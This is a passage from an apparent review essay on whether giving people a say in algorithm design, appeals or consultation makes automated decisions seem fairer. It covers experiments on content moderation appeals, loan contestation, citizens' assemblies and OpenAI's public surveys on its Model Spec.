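Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the inputs did not. This is surprising, because most people have opinions about whether a model should consider, say, a student's family income, but few can have strong views about how it is trained. If participants only wanted to use their knowledge, changing the inputs should have helped more. Perhaps the choice of algorithm seemed more important, or perhaps people are more committed to something they have picked as a whole. Either explanation would count against the idea that participation works by letting people build their values into a system.

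Having both kinds of control was no better than having one. By contrast, Hunton's newspaper employees gave the highest fairness ratings when they had both a voice and a choice. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since one concerns willingness to use a model and the other perceived fairness. There are also doubts about Hunton's data. Still, the results suggest that designers should not assume every extra form of control will help.

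Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated earlier work on outcome control, using participants from the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and only partly reproduced the results. The more recent replication by Bohlen and colleagues was clearer, so the effect is probably real but less dependable than it appeared in the first experiments.

Like the other work on algorithm aversion, their study measured people's willingness to use a model rather than how fair they thought it was. Participants also worked alone, in a single session, and picked from options that the researchers had prepared. In a real co-design project, much of the time goes to arguments with other stakeholders.

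### Changing a result and designing a rule

A system can let people change its results even if none of them helped design it. Lee and colleagues designed their interface themselves, though they tested it informally along the way, and Spliddit's rule was fixed before the participants arrived. By contrast, the food charity gave stakeholders a say in the rule but left each final choice to a dispatcher. If both projects made an algorithm seem fairer, it was probably for partly different reasons.

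Eight participants in the food-division study disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness. They could try to persuade their group to move a chocolate bar, but the algorithm would still give the next group the division with the largest product of scores. Similarly, a nurse who can swap one Sunday shift still works under a rule that gives new staff most of the Sundays. She may have to ask for a swap every month, whereas changing the rule would permanently help her and the other new nurses.

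People also know more about who will benefit when they change an algorithm's results than when they change the algorithm itself. Someone who alters a finished division can see exactly who gains and loses, so it is hard to tell whether she thinks the new version is fairer or just prefers it. Someone who decides how much seniority should count in next year's schedule cannot be sure which shifts she will get. Her judgement of the rule might depend less on self-interest, although a senior nurse can still make a good guess about her shifts.

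Changing an algorithm's rules and changing its results may also differ in how fair they seem to everyone else. A rule applies to the whole ward, while a changed result is an exception, which could make a schedule seem fairer to one nurse but less fair to the colleague who covers her shift. In the laboratory, every member of a small group sat in front of the same screen and could object to a change. If 200 nurses could each alter a schedule, their changes would conflict, and if only some of them could, the rest might see favouritism.

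## Online experiments that give people a brief say

People who adjust a forecast or move a chocolate bar change a result directly. Consultation usually gives people less power, because they can explain their views or object to a decision, but someone else decides. Online experiments are a cheap way to test whether this limited say makes a decision seem fairer, by offering it to some participants and not others. The results so far are mixed, and nobody in these experiments helped to design an algorithm.

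### A long interview and a lost vote

In their experiment on policy votes, Fulay and colleagues tested both the effect of having given an interview about one's life and opinions and the effect of seeing what other participants thought.

An AI interviewer with a female voice talked to each interviewee for about 45 minutes. It asked where they grew up, who had influenced them and what they liked about their job, and then moved on to three policies. These were setting a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and giving domestic job applicants strong priority over foreign ones. A week later, the interviewees voted on the three proposals. Other people voted without being interviewed.

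After each vote, 86 of the 181 participants explored a display of other people's views. Each interviewee appeared as a small figure, positioned according to a second AI model's prediction of how strongly that person would support the proposal. These participants had to open three profiles, chosen to cover low, medium and high support, and could play recordings of the interviewees describing their experiences. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes. The other 95 participants went straight from voting to the decision.

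The decisions were fictional, and participants could not affect them. The software always announced the opposite of what a participant had voted for. To make the display match, it picked a sample of interviewees whose average predicted support fit the announced result. Someone who voted for the $30 minimum wage saw a sample with average predicted support of 41 out of 100 and was told that the proposal had failed, while an opponent saw one with an average of 63 and was told that it had passed.

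### Feeling heard without trusting the process more

Fulay and colleagues estimated the effects with a regression that also allowed for participants' age, politics, earlier opinions and so on. Without those extra terms it is

rating = baseline + a × interview + b × display + c × (interview × display)

where "interview" is 1 for people who gave one and 0 for everyone else, and "display" works the same way. The last term is an interaction. If c is zero, the two effects simply add up. If c is negative, people who got both gained less than the sum of the separate effects.

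For trust in the process, a was 0.19, b was 0.71 and c was −0.53, all in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings varied. So the display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview, but the estimate for interviewees is much smaller:

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

The same sums give the estimated position of each group relative to the people who had neither the interview nor the display.

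| Group | People | Felt heard | Trust | Willingness to abide by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interview only | 48 | +0.51 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| Display only | 44 | +0.29 | +0.71 | +0.34 |
| Both | 42 | +0.60 | +0.37 | +0.22 |

The interview clearly made people feel more heard, but its effects on trust and on willingness to abide by the decisions were too small to distinguish from zero.

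The result on feeling heard comes mostly from one of three questions. Agreement with "I felt heard during this process" rose by about two points, on what was probably a seven-point scale. Agreement that "my input was valuable" rose by only 0.63 points, which was not significant after Fulay and colleagues corrected for asking several questions. The interview made almost no difference to whether people thought the proposals reflected their own opinions and experiences. The three answers did not correlate well with each other, and Fulay and colleagues suspect they worded the last question badly. Still, the obvious reading is that people felt listened to but were much less sure that it mattered.

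This is a problem for the group-value account, according to which a respectful hearing should make a process seem fairer even if it changes nothing. A defender of that account could reply that the listener was a machine. In the workload experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, the man who heard students out also set their schedule, so his attention was a sign of what he thought of them. Being interviewed by an AI that asks everyone the same questions is poor evidence that anybody in charge respects you. Some participants did find the AI easier to talk to than a person who might judge them, but being able to speak freely is not a reason to trust the vote.

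The display worked better, perhaps because it gave people evidence that a vote had taken place and showed roughly how opinion divided. People who didn't see it had only the software's report of the result, and one of them, who had given an interview, called the system "rigged". A participant who had seen the display valued it because "usually you don't get to see" how people voted. How long people spent listening to the recordings made little difference to most of their ratings, which also suggests that the personal stories were not the main source of trust. However, everyone who used the display got both the stories and the spread of opinion, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

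This finding is uncomfortable because the display made people trust a vote more even though the software had fixed the result in advance and selected a crowd to fit it. Fulay and colleagues had a good reason to fix the result, since they wanted to study people who lose. But an employer could do the same with a staff consultation, and the staff would presumably trust it more too.

Willingness to abide by the decisions rose about half as much as trust did, and the increase was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the Swedish experiments on public decisions, procedures similarly improved perceived fairness more than acceptance. The display barely changed people's support for the three policies.

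### Do people who invest more resent losing more?

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interaction may have occurred because the interviewees felt more invested in the process, and so reacted worse when the decisions went against them. This would be a problem for participatory design, which takes far more than 45 minutes of people's time. Such a reaction would also resemble the frustration effect.

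If investment causes resentment, people who gave an interview and then lost without seeing the display should have had less trust than people who had neither the interview nor the display. Their trust was slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. Resentment might have cancelled out some benefit of being heard, but a theory that allows for this can fit almost any result.

A narrower version does better. Among people who saw the display, interviewees trusted the process less than the others did, by

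0.53 − 0.19 = 0.34 standard deviations.

Perhaps people resent losing a vote more when they have told their life story and then see how many others disagree with them. But this does not easily explain why the same pattern appears in how much people said they had learned about the three topics. The display alone raised this by 0.93 and the interview alone by 0.47, but the two together raised it by only 0.68. It is not obvious why resentment at losing a vote on the minimum wage would make people learn less about it. A worse mood that led interviewees to give lower ratings on everything does not explain the pattern either, because there was little or no interaction in how rational they found other participants or how much they thought they had in common with them.

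Another possibility is that the interview and the display had some of the same effects. Someone who has just spent 45 minutes thinking about immigration and wages may have less to gain from hearing other people's thoughts on them. That would explain why the interviewees gained less from the display, but not why they ended up with lower trust than people who had seen only the display.

The interviewees also had more to be suspicious about than people who had not been interviewed, who had no profile to check. Interviewees could see how the software had summarised them and where it had placed them, and they could correct a wrong placement. Its predictions put people on the wrong side of a proposal about 18 per cent of the time. Some interviewees doubted whether anyone would ever open their profile, and one wondered whether the percentages were real until they heard their own voice.

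Differences in who was recruited may explain this result. The interviewees had agreed in advance to two sessions and to sharing recordings of their voices with strangers, and they had come back a week later. The people without interviews were new recruits who had made no such commitment. Fulay and colleagues applied the same filters to both groups and adjusted for demographics, but the groups may still have differed in ways that affected how they responded to the display. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the display than about the interview.

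The interaction may also be partly chance. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.95 to −0.11, so the true figure could be close to zero. The experiment had 18 summary measures, and the interactions for two of them, trust (p = 0.04) and learning (p = 0.01), passed the p < 0.05 threshold. About one in twenty interactions should pass it by luck alone.

The main obstacle to testing the resentment idea is that nobody in the experiment won a vote. If the idea is right, giving an interview should lower trust among losers and raise it, or at least not lower it, among winners. If interviewees are instead just more sceptical of the display, they should trust it less whether they win or lose. One interviewee said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard", which suggests that results affect whether people feel they have had a say.

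### Appeals against content moderation

An appeal, unlike an interview, gives people their say after the decision, when they already know they have lost. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on appeals against content moderation, the process by which social media companies remove posts or suspend accounts. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured whether people thought the automated decision was fair, accountable and trustworthy, and how much control they felt they had.

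None of the forms of appeal improved any of these ratings. This surprised Vaccaro and her co-authors, and it goes against the expectation that voice helps in almost any setting. Appeals are among the most common ways companies offer people a say in automated decisions, so this null result matters more than one for an invented procedure.

However, the setting was unfavourable to appeals. *AppealMod* (2023), a paper about how moderators cope with appeals from users, points out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. Participants lost whatever they argued, so the experiment tested an appeal without outcome control and cannot show how people would react to appeals that sometimes succeed.

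The control account predicts this null result. The result is harder to reconcile with the workload experiment, where commenting on a decision made it seem fairer to students even when it was already final. Those students, however, had an attentive human listener. Many of Vaccaro's participants asked for a human to review their case, which suggests that typing into a form did not make them feel listened to.

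Some people also used their appeals to object to the inconsistency of the whole system, to the use of automation, or to content moderation itself. An appeals process cannot satisfy someone who thinks the company should not remove posts at all.

In the same line of research, Vaccaro's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, reports that control settings made people more satisfied with social media whether or not the settings worked. An appeal that could not succeed, however, did not improve perceived fairness. These are different outcomes, and satisfaction may be easier to raise. But a fake setting is also much harder to detect. Someone who adjusts a news feed and sees a few different posts the next day can easily believe that the setting caused the change, whereas someone who appeals a suspension and remains suspended can hardly miss that the appeal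 failed.

In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) went on to involve users in designing better ways to contest decisions. According to the dissertation, people wanted the platform to help them make their arguments, and they wanted a representative, access to the process, and compassion. The wish for a representative recalls the American litigants who liked having an attorney speak for them. A blank form lets people speak but doesn't help those who write badly or don't know the rules.

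### A text box for complaints

A blank text box at least gives people a sense of having expressed themselves. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) studied how users report posts they think break the rules. They randomly assigned each of 2,936 Americans one of 54 versions of a reporting form. The versions differed in how they classified violations, whether they showed the platform's guidelines, whether they had a text box for comments, and what they revealed about who would review the report.

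People who had the text box felt they had more of a voice, and people who saw the guidelines thought the process was more transparent. Both results are believable but limited. Shim and Jhaver defined voice as being able to express one's objections fully, so a box for objections was almost certain to increase it. Asking people who have just left a design workshop whether they could express their views has the same problem.

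The participants were also reporting someone else's post in a simulation, so they had little at stake. They wanted prompt news of what happened to their reports, information about how the reviews worked, and some assurance that the reviewers were politically neutral, none of which the box gave them. Perhaps most useful to a designer, they also wanted to be able to highlight the offending part of a post, which would make a complaint easier to write and to act on.

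### The right to contest a refused loan

The most encouraging result on appeals comes from *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant who was refused a loan after an algorithm assessed her online application. They used a fictional applicant so that participants' own gains and losses would not affect their judgement, and they registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

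They randomly varied four features of the story:

- Explanation: some participants learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have got the loan approved. Others saw only a list of the information that Kim had provided.
- Human oversight: in one version, the decision was fully automated. In the other, a bank employee checked any case in which the algorithm had low confidence.
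- Appeal: Kim could not appeal, or could object and send new information to whoever or whatever had made the original decision, or could ask a different person to decide again from the same information.
- Stakes: Kim wanted the loan for a house or for a holiday.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure on seven questions, each from −3 to 3. Being able to appeal raised the average score substantially, and both kinds of appeal raised it by about the same amount. The effect did not detectably depend on the explanation, on human oversight or on the size of the stakes. Because the stakes were Kim's and not the participants' own, the result about stakes is weak evidence about people who could lose their own home.

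In an unplanned analysis, Yurrita and colleagues also looked at the seven questions separately. Appeals mainly affected answers about whether the decision could be corrected. They accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in those answers, after setting aside what the other features explained, but only 14 per cent of the variation in the whole procedural score. A reader who has just learned that Kim can appeal will naturally say that the decision can be corrected, and that answer alone can raise the whole score. If it rises by three points and the other six do not change, the average rises by 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43 points.

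Another part of the effect was that appeals made people think Kim had more of a voice. Their average rating stayed below zero, though, which means they still tended to disagree.

| Kim's options | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask for a new human decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

An appeal made the procedure look less bad but did not convince people that Kim had much say. The low ratings seem reasonable, because Kim had no part in choosing what the bank asked about or how much each answer counted, and an appeal is only a chance that somebody will change their mind.

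Participants also rated how fair the process was overall. These ratings were 0.87 points higher for each additional point on the procedural scale. Yurrita and colleagues mainly used the overall ratings to test this association, not to compare versions of the story with and without an appeal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a right to appeal improves people's view of the procedure, but less direct evidence that it makes the whole decision seem fair.

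Human oversight made no difference to the procedural score (p = 0.95). A high p-value can mean merely that a study was too small, so Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

probability of the data if oversight has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has one = 7.43

That is moderate evidence that there was no effect, not just a failure to find one. If anything, oversight made people slightly more doubtful that the process was consistent and unbiased.

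This is puzzling because people often ask for human involvement. In the same experiment, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more of it, whether or not the story already included some, and at the food charity almost everyone was glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice. The kind of oversight may explain the difference. The charity's dispatchers chose every recipient, and participants knew who they were. Kim's bank employee was a stranger who checked only doubtful cases for quality control. Some participants wanted Kim to be able to talk to a person, or wanted someone to show compassion in a borderline case, and this employee offered neither. Others liked having no people involved because it made the process quick.

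Earlier studies also disagree. Yurrita and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found no sign that people thought decisions were fairer when a human supervised the algorithm, while Nagtegaal found that public employees considered some managerial procedures fairer when humans and algorithms shared the work.

### Why appeals helped Kim and not social media users

The loan experiment found a benefit from appeals and the content moderation experiment did not, which may be at least partly because the researchers asked different questions. Yurrita's procedural scale includes an item that almost any appeals process would improve, while Vaccaro and her co-authors asked about fairness, accountability, trustworthiness and control. Yurrita and colleagues might have found a weaker result if they had asked only about overall fairness.

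The studies also differ in when they measured opinions. The people reading about Kim learned that an appeal was possible and gave their ratings before any appeal had a result. Vaccaro's participants wrote appeals and still faced a bad outcome. People may think better of a decision when they can appeal it, then lose that good opinion when the appeal fails. If so, a hospital that surveyed nurses on the day it announced an appeals process for its shift software would get more favorable answers than if it waited until they had lost a few appeals.

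People also already have opinions about familiar companies. Kim's bank had no history, so participants could take its promise of a fair review at face value. Social media users have years of experience with platforms, and the title *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* suggests that some had stopped expecting much from them. A new form is unlikely to raise their expectations.

The experiments varied in so many ways that it is hard to say which of these differences matters most. A useful next step would be to make real decisions about participants, such as whether they get a small payment, and let a known share of appeals succeed.

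### Objecting to a case and objecting to a rule

In both experiments on appeals, people could object only to a single decision, yet many seem to have wanted to object to the rules. Before the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would like to contest about a refused home loan. Nearly half (28) mentioned the factors behind the decision and how much each counted. Ten objected to the use of AI. Similarly, Vaccaro's participants used a form meant for one post to argue about the purpose of moderation.

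An appeal is a poor way to change an algorithm's rules. Even if a sympathetic reviewer approved Kim's loan, the algorithm would apply the same rules to the next applicant. Changing those rules would take process control, which participatory design is supposed to give people.

People with no expertise in lending still have opinions about such rules. The fictional bank asked for the same ten pieces of information, including Kim's education and number of dependants, whatever the loan was for. Participants thought these factors clearly less appropriate for a holiday loan than for a home loan. The loan's purpose explained 25 per cent of the variation in their answers, one of the larger effects in the experiment and one that Yurrita and colleagues had not predicted. A bank that consulted customers while designing the algorithm could have asked about this and dropped some of the questions for small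 loans, but neither of the appeals in the experiment would have changed what the bank asked.

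## Whether people who did not take part see the system as fairer

Most participatory projects consult only a few of the people they affect. A hospital might invite 12 of its 200 nurses to help design a schedule that the other 188 would also have to work under. If participation makes the schedule seem fairer only to those 12, it will do little for the nurses as a whole.

The natural test would be to tell only some of the 188 people that colleagues had helped design the schedule. The closest experiments on algorithms varied other things, such as which team built the system or what information it used. Political scientists have run tests closer to this one, but on public decisions instead of algorithms.

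### Reading about who built an algorithm

In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the "Masters" qualification, each worker read a randomly assigned short description of how the algorithm was developed before learning whether they had passed. Workers had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly to continue. The 579 workers in the analysis then answered six questions about fairness, and the researchers averaged each worker's answers into a score from 1 to 7.

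| What varied | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| The worker failed, instead of passing | −1.04 |
| Error rates differed between demographic groups, instead of being similar | −0.40 |
| The platform's computer scientists built the algorithm, instead of an outside firm | +0.13 |
| Computer scientists and other staff built it together, instead of an outside firm | +0.20 |
| It used machine learning, instead of rules written by experts | +0.14 |
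| The platform published details of how it worked, instead of nothing | −0.15 |
| Staff considered each case, instead of leaving the decision to the algorithm | +0.09 |

Only the first two effects were statistically significant. The five effects of the development process together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

Nobody in the story consulted the workers, so the result does not show that outsiders are indifferent to participation. The closest thing to participation was the team that included other staff, but they worked for the platform and the algorithm would not evaluate them. Published details and case-by-case review do not give workers a say in the design either.

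The estimate for the mixed team is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.137, or about −0.07 to 0.47,

so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of bias.

The design team did seem to matter when the algorithm looked biased. Among workers who passed, the mixed team scored an estimated 0.35 points lower than the outside firm when error rates were similar, a difference that could easily be chance. When error rates differed between groups, the mixed team scored higher by

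1.07 − 0.35 = 0.72 points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that workers may have trusted an internal team to have good reasons for the uneven error rates, but doubted that an outside firm had their interests in mind. If so, people may ask who designed a system only once something about it looks wrong. However, the interaction behind this explanation was one of ten in the analysis, and the researchers had not predicted it.

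Wang and colleagues also suspect that some workers did not believe the description, or did not know what difference the development process would make. Some wanted more human involvement, while one worker liked that there was "no human error from an Amazon employee". Opposite reactions like these cancel out in an average. People told about a design workshop could also react in opposite ways, if some took it as a sign of respect and others as a sign that amateurs had written the rules.

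### An algorithm chosen by another worker

*The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers asked 114 "selectors" to each recommend one of two algorithms for hiring people to label pictures of dogs by breed. They then told 1,404 other workers that a selector had chosen the algorithm that would decide whether to hire them.

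None of this was true. There was no algorithm, and the researchers hired workers at random. The deception let them separate people's views of an algorithm from its actual decisions. They explained the deception to everyone afterwards.

The simplest of the three supposed algorithms used only a worker's performance on ten dog pictures. Another added the worker's eyesight and age, and the most accurate also added the occupation and income of the worker's parents. Selectors strongly preferred the more accurate algorithm in each pair and usually called it fairer too.

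Workers' opinions depended more on their situation. Those who got the job hardly cared which algorithm had supposedly picked them. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures were more satisfied, and more inclined to think the decision justified, when the algorithm used more than their performance. Rejected workers who did not see the figures rated all three algorithms similarly. But each worker could keep a $1 bonus or share it with the selector, and fewer of this last group shared it if the algorithm had used their parents' jobs and income.

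Workers with poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower, on a five-point scale, than workers with normal or good eyesight. This gap was larger than the gap between people who got the job and people who did not. Older workers and those with low-income parents did not give lower ratings like this.

Selectors and workers came from the same website, so they were presumably similar people, but they judged the algorithms from different positions. A selector had no job to lose and could treat eyesight as just more useful data. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since selectors compared two algorithms directly while workers rated their experience of one. Even so, the disagreement is a reason for caution about letting a few people speak for everyone else. For example, twelve nurses with good eyesight could design a rule that seems fair to them without thinking to ask a colleague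 who can't drive at night.

Every worker was told that a fellow recruit had chosen the algorithm, so the experiment can't show whether knowing this made the decision seem fairer. Estornell and colleagues could have tested this by telling half the workers that the researchers had chosen it. Even then, they would have tested only a limited form of participation, since the recruit chose between just two algorithms.

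### Decisions by citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies pose the same problem on a larger scale. A government invites a few dozen or a few hundred randomly chosen people to hear from experts, discuss an issue and recommend what to do. Everyone else hears about it through the news or not at all. Several experiments have tested whether these outsiders think a decision is fairer when an assembly was involved.

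Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, analysed twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all twelve, people thought a participatory process was fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the result. But nine were Swedish studies of referendums and school classes, where people could mostly take part themselves. Only the three Dutch experiments tested how people reacted when the organisers had left them out.

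In the Dutch experiments, participants watched a short cartoon about a decision in their own municipality. One concerned a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees. Another concerned whether to spend new money on police officers or on social workers to help schoolchildren, and the last concerned which of these two services to cut. In one version of each story, the mayor and councillors made the decision. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed it and the council did what most of them wanted. The effects in *Process vs. Outcome?* are on a scale from 0 to 1:

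| Decision | People | Effect of the residents' forum | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee centre | 796 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| New spending | 760 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Cuts | 915 | +0.07 | +0.09 |

The forum raised perceived fairness by about 0.4 to 1.4 points on the original seven-point scale. The effect was much larger for new spending, and it is not clear why. People may judge a process more favorably when it hands out money, but that experiment also worded the fairness question differently, which may explain some of the gap.

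The forum increased perceived fairness about equally for people who won and people who lost. This is encouraging, because winners need little persuading, but it differs from the usual finding that a fair procedure matters more when the result is bad.

These results probably overstate the benefit of a forum. All participants first heard that some residents wanted one, and the comparison group then learned that the municipality had decided not to hold it. That group may have rated the municipality lower because it refused. Most people affected by an algorithm never hear that anyone proposed a design workshop, so they wouldn't react to a refusal in this way.

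### When the government ignores the advice

The Dutch councils always did what the forum wanted, but real governments do not always do so. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) mention in *Scaling Up?* that the French government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations from a citizens' convention on climate change and modified or watered down another 37 per cent.

To see how outsiders react, one study asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week. Respondents then read an invented account in which either parliament or a referendum had decided against what they wanted, with or without advice from a citizens' assembly.

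An assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10 if the final decision followed its advice, and by 0.45 if it did not. A referendum raised it by 1.47. People evidently preferred a vote open to everyone over a discussion among a few, but the assembly still raised perceived fairness among those it left out. Most of that increase came from people with little trust in politicians.

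The cases where parliament decided are the most relevant to algorithms, because an employer or company usually makes the final decision about them. In those cases, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 1.24 points if parliament followed its advice. If parliament did not, the increase was only 0.31 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Parliament's decision always went against the participants, so the assembly had disagreed with them whenever parliament followed its recommendation and agreed with them whenever parliament overruled it. Participants thought the process fairer when ordinary citizens had heard the evidence and disagreed with them. They may have valued the citizens' involvement, or they may have taken the recommendation as evidence that the policy they disliked was sensible. A hospital would see the same rise in perceived fairness either way, but if the second explanation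 is right, advice from a respected expert might raise it as much as a workshop would.

Flemish participants reacted much more strongly to a government that ignored its assembly. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022), 3,102 members of an online panel read invented newspaper articles about how to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 citizens chosen by lot recommended two measures, such as new bicycle lanes, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without an assembly.

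Compared with a government that decided after internal discussion, one that followed the assembly scored 0.64 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale, and one that ignored it scored 0.64 points lower. The software chose the measures at random, so how much people liked the result is unlikely to explain these differences. Adopting one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower support for the government, its process and its decision slightly, by between 0.15 and 0.32 points.

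This looks like the frustration effect, except that the people who reacted had not given any input themselves. A hospital that ran a workshop and discarded its ideas could therefore annoy everyone on the ward who found out, including those who did not attend.

The Irish and Flemish results may have differed partly because of their comparison groups. All the Irish participants read that the government could consult an assembly, so those then told it had not may have thought less of the process as a result. The Flemish comparison articles never mentioned the possibility. If this explains the difference, the Flemish result is a better guide to what happens when an organisation consults people who were not expecting to be consulted. Irish people also have more experience of real assemblies, some of whose proposals never became law, so they may not expect a government to follow all the advice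 it gets.

When governments followed the advice, the increases were fairly similar across studies. Ratings rose by about a tenth of the scale in Ireland (0.96 points on a 10-point range) and Flanders (0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 7), and two of the three Dutch increases were slightly smaller. These gains are modest but useful, given that participants only read about the process.

### Who attends and what they say

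A design workshop may not do as well as an assembly. Organisers choose an assembly's members by lot, so every outsider could have been picked, whereas a workshop usually consists of volunteers or people chosen by a manager. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders are more supportive of an assembly and its conclusions when they see its members as people like themselves. Night staff who learn that only day nurses attended a workshop, for example, have less reason to think it represented them.

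Outsiders also don't necessarily want the participants to have full control. *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger) describes experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which citizens were very reluctant to give assemblies binding power. This suggests that the most empowering form of participation may not seem the fairest. The 12 nurses might want to control the schedule, while the other 188 would prefer them to advise and a manager to answer for the result. Even if outsiders want the manager to keep the final say, they may still object when she uses it.

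Showing outsiders what participants said may help more than announcing that a consultation took place. For *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that finds and summarises residents' comments at city council meetings, with links to the recordings. Seventy-two people in Ann Arbor and Seattle answered a survey, used the tool for a median of about seven minutes, and answered most of the same questions again after two days.

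The share who agreed that local government heard their own voice rose from 28 to 46 per cent, although they had only read and watched other people. The share who thought commenters could influence the council barely changed (49 to 51 per cent). The tool did not show how councillors had voted, so it gave people no reason to revise that belief. One participant wanted to know "if public opinion shaped decisions".

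The study had no control group, and answering the survey once may have affected people's second answers. People can also feel heard without thinking a decision is fair. But showing people others' views increased trust in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, so there is some reason to think that a hospital should publish what the 12 nurses argued about and which of their ideas it used.

### OpenAI's surveys of the public

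Almost everyone who uses a chatbot had no part in designing it. OpenAI has tried to involve some of these people by asking for opinions on its Model Spec, which sets out the values and rules its models should follow. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how the models should behave. The company compared their views with the Model Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and made some changes based on the disagreements.

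This is consultation, since OpenAI had written the rules and decided which changes to make. It also changed the document rather than changing a model directly. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document guides training and evaluation, so a new rule should eventually affect how a chatbot behaves. But OpenAI reported that its models, though better at following the document than before, still had considerable room to improve, so a user who hears that the public changed a rule cannot assume that the chatbot follows it.

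OpenAI's summary of the survey reports how much people agreed with the rules, not whether other users think the rules are fairer because the company surveyed people. Someone could agree with every rule and still think it unfair for one company to write them. Agreement may also make the process harder to judge, because people who like the rules have little reason to ask how the company wrote them.

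The company could measure the effect on outsiders quite easily by telling a random half of a group of users that the public had helped to revise a rule. It would also need to tell some users about suggestions it had turned down, because the Flemish experiment suggests that people who learn that an organisation followed only some of the advice it received may think less of the organisation than if it had never asked.

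## How expertise and personal stake change the effect

A nurse who hears that 12 colleagues helped design the shift schedule may wonder whether they were qualified. They probably know the setting well, including which handovers go wrong and how people feel after a third night in a row, but they may know nothing about algorithms, such as what the software does when it can't satisfy every rule at once. A project can use one kind of expertise without the other. The food charity's participants could not program, but they knew how donations worked, and comparing pairs of pantries was enough to turn that knowledge into a model.

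A nurse's stake in her work schedule may be large if she has young children and small if she is about to retire. Expertise and stake could both change how much fairer a system seems to people who have a say in it, but hardly any studies have tested this directly. Most of the research is about which decision-makers people trust, or how much people mind a bad result.

### Experts and juries of users

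Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 American Facebook users to judge decisions about real posts that might break rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation. The researchers picked posts that people disagreed about. Each participant saw four decisions, which software had chosen at random, and read that they came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of ordinary users. Participants answered five questions about each process, including one on fairness and impartiality, for a total score from 5 to 25.

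In Pan and colleagues' study, the expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm. The researchers had expected the jury to do best, because juries give ordinary people a share of power. The panel's 1.02-point lead over the contractors could be due to chance, and so could the tiny gap between the jury and the algorithm.

Participants' comments suggest that they doubted their fellow users. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent thought that nobody would vet them properly. One objected that jurors "are randomly chosen and could be just about anybody", although random selection is supposed to be a strength of citizens' assemblies. Participants mostly trusted the experts, although the description of them was so short that one participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

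Fan and Zhang reported a more favourable result in *Digital Juries* (2020). Their 82 participants served on six-person juries that decided how toxic a post was and what to do about it. In one version, jurors voted without seeing each other's answers, and in another they discussed the case in a chatroom for at least four minutes. Participants rated juries above the usual practice, in which the platform decides alone, for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not for efficacy. Of the options, 55 per cent liked the usual practice least.

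The two studies are compatible, because Fan and Zhang did not offer an expert panel, and Pan and colleagues found no clear difference between juries and contractors. The studies also put people in different positions. Someone who has served on a jury knows that she took the job seriously and has seen whether the five others did. Pan's participants had only a sentence or two about strangers. If this explains part of the gap between the findings, the 12 nurses in a design workshop will tend to overestimate how much their involvement reassures everyone else.

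The jurors in Fan and Zhang's study disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it. Those who preferred the usual moderation by paid moderators and algorithms cited its speed and expertise.

### How laypeople can seem more competent

Pan's sample was small, and "a jury of users" is only one way to involve the public. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate 20 bodies that might decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Participants had to imagine disagreeing with the decision, so liking the result could not explain their ratings. The bodies varied in membership, size, whether lay members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether members discussed the content with each other.

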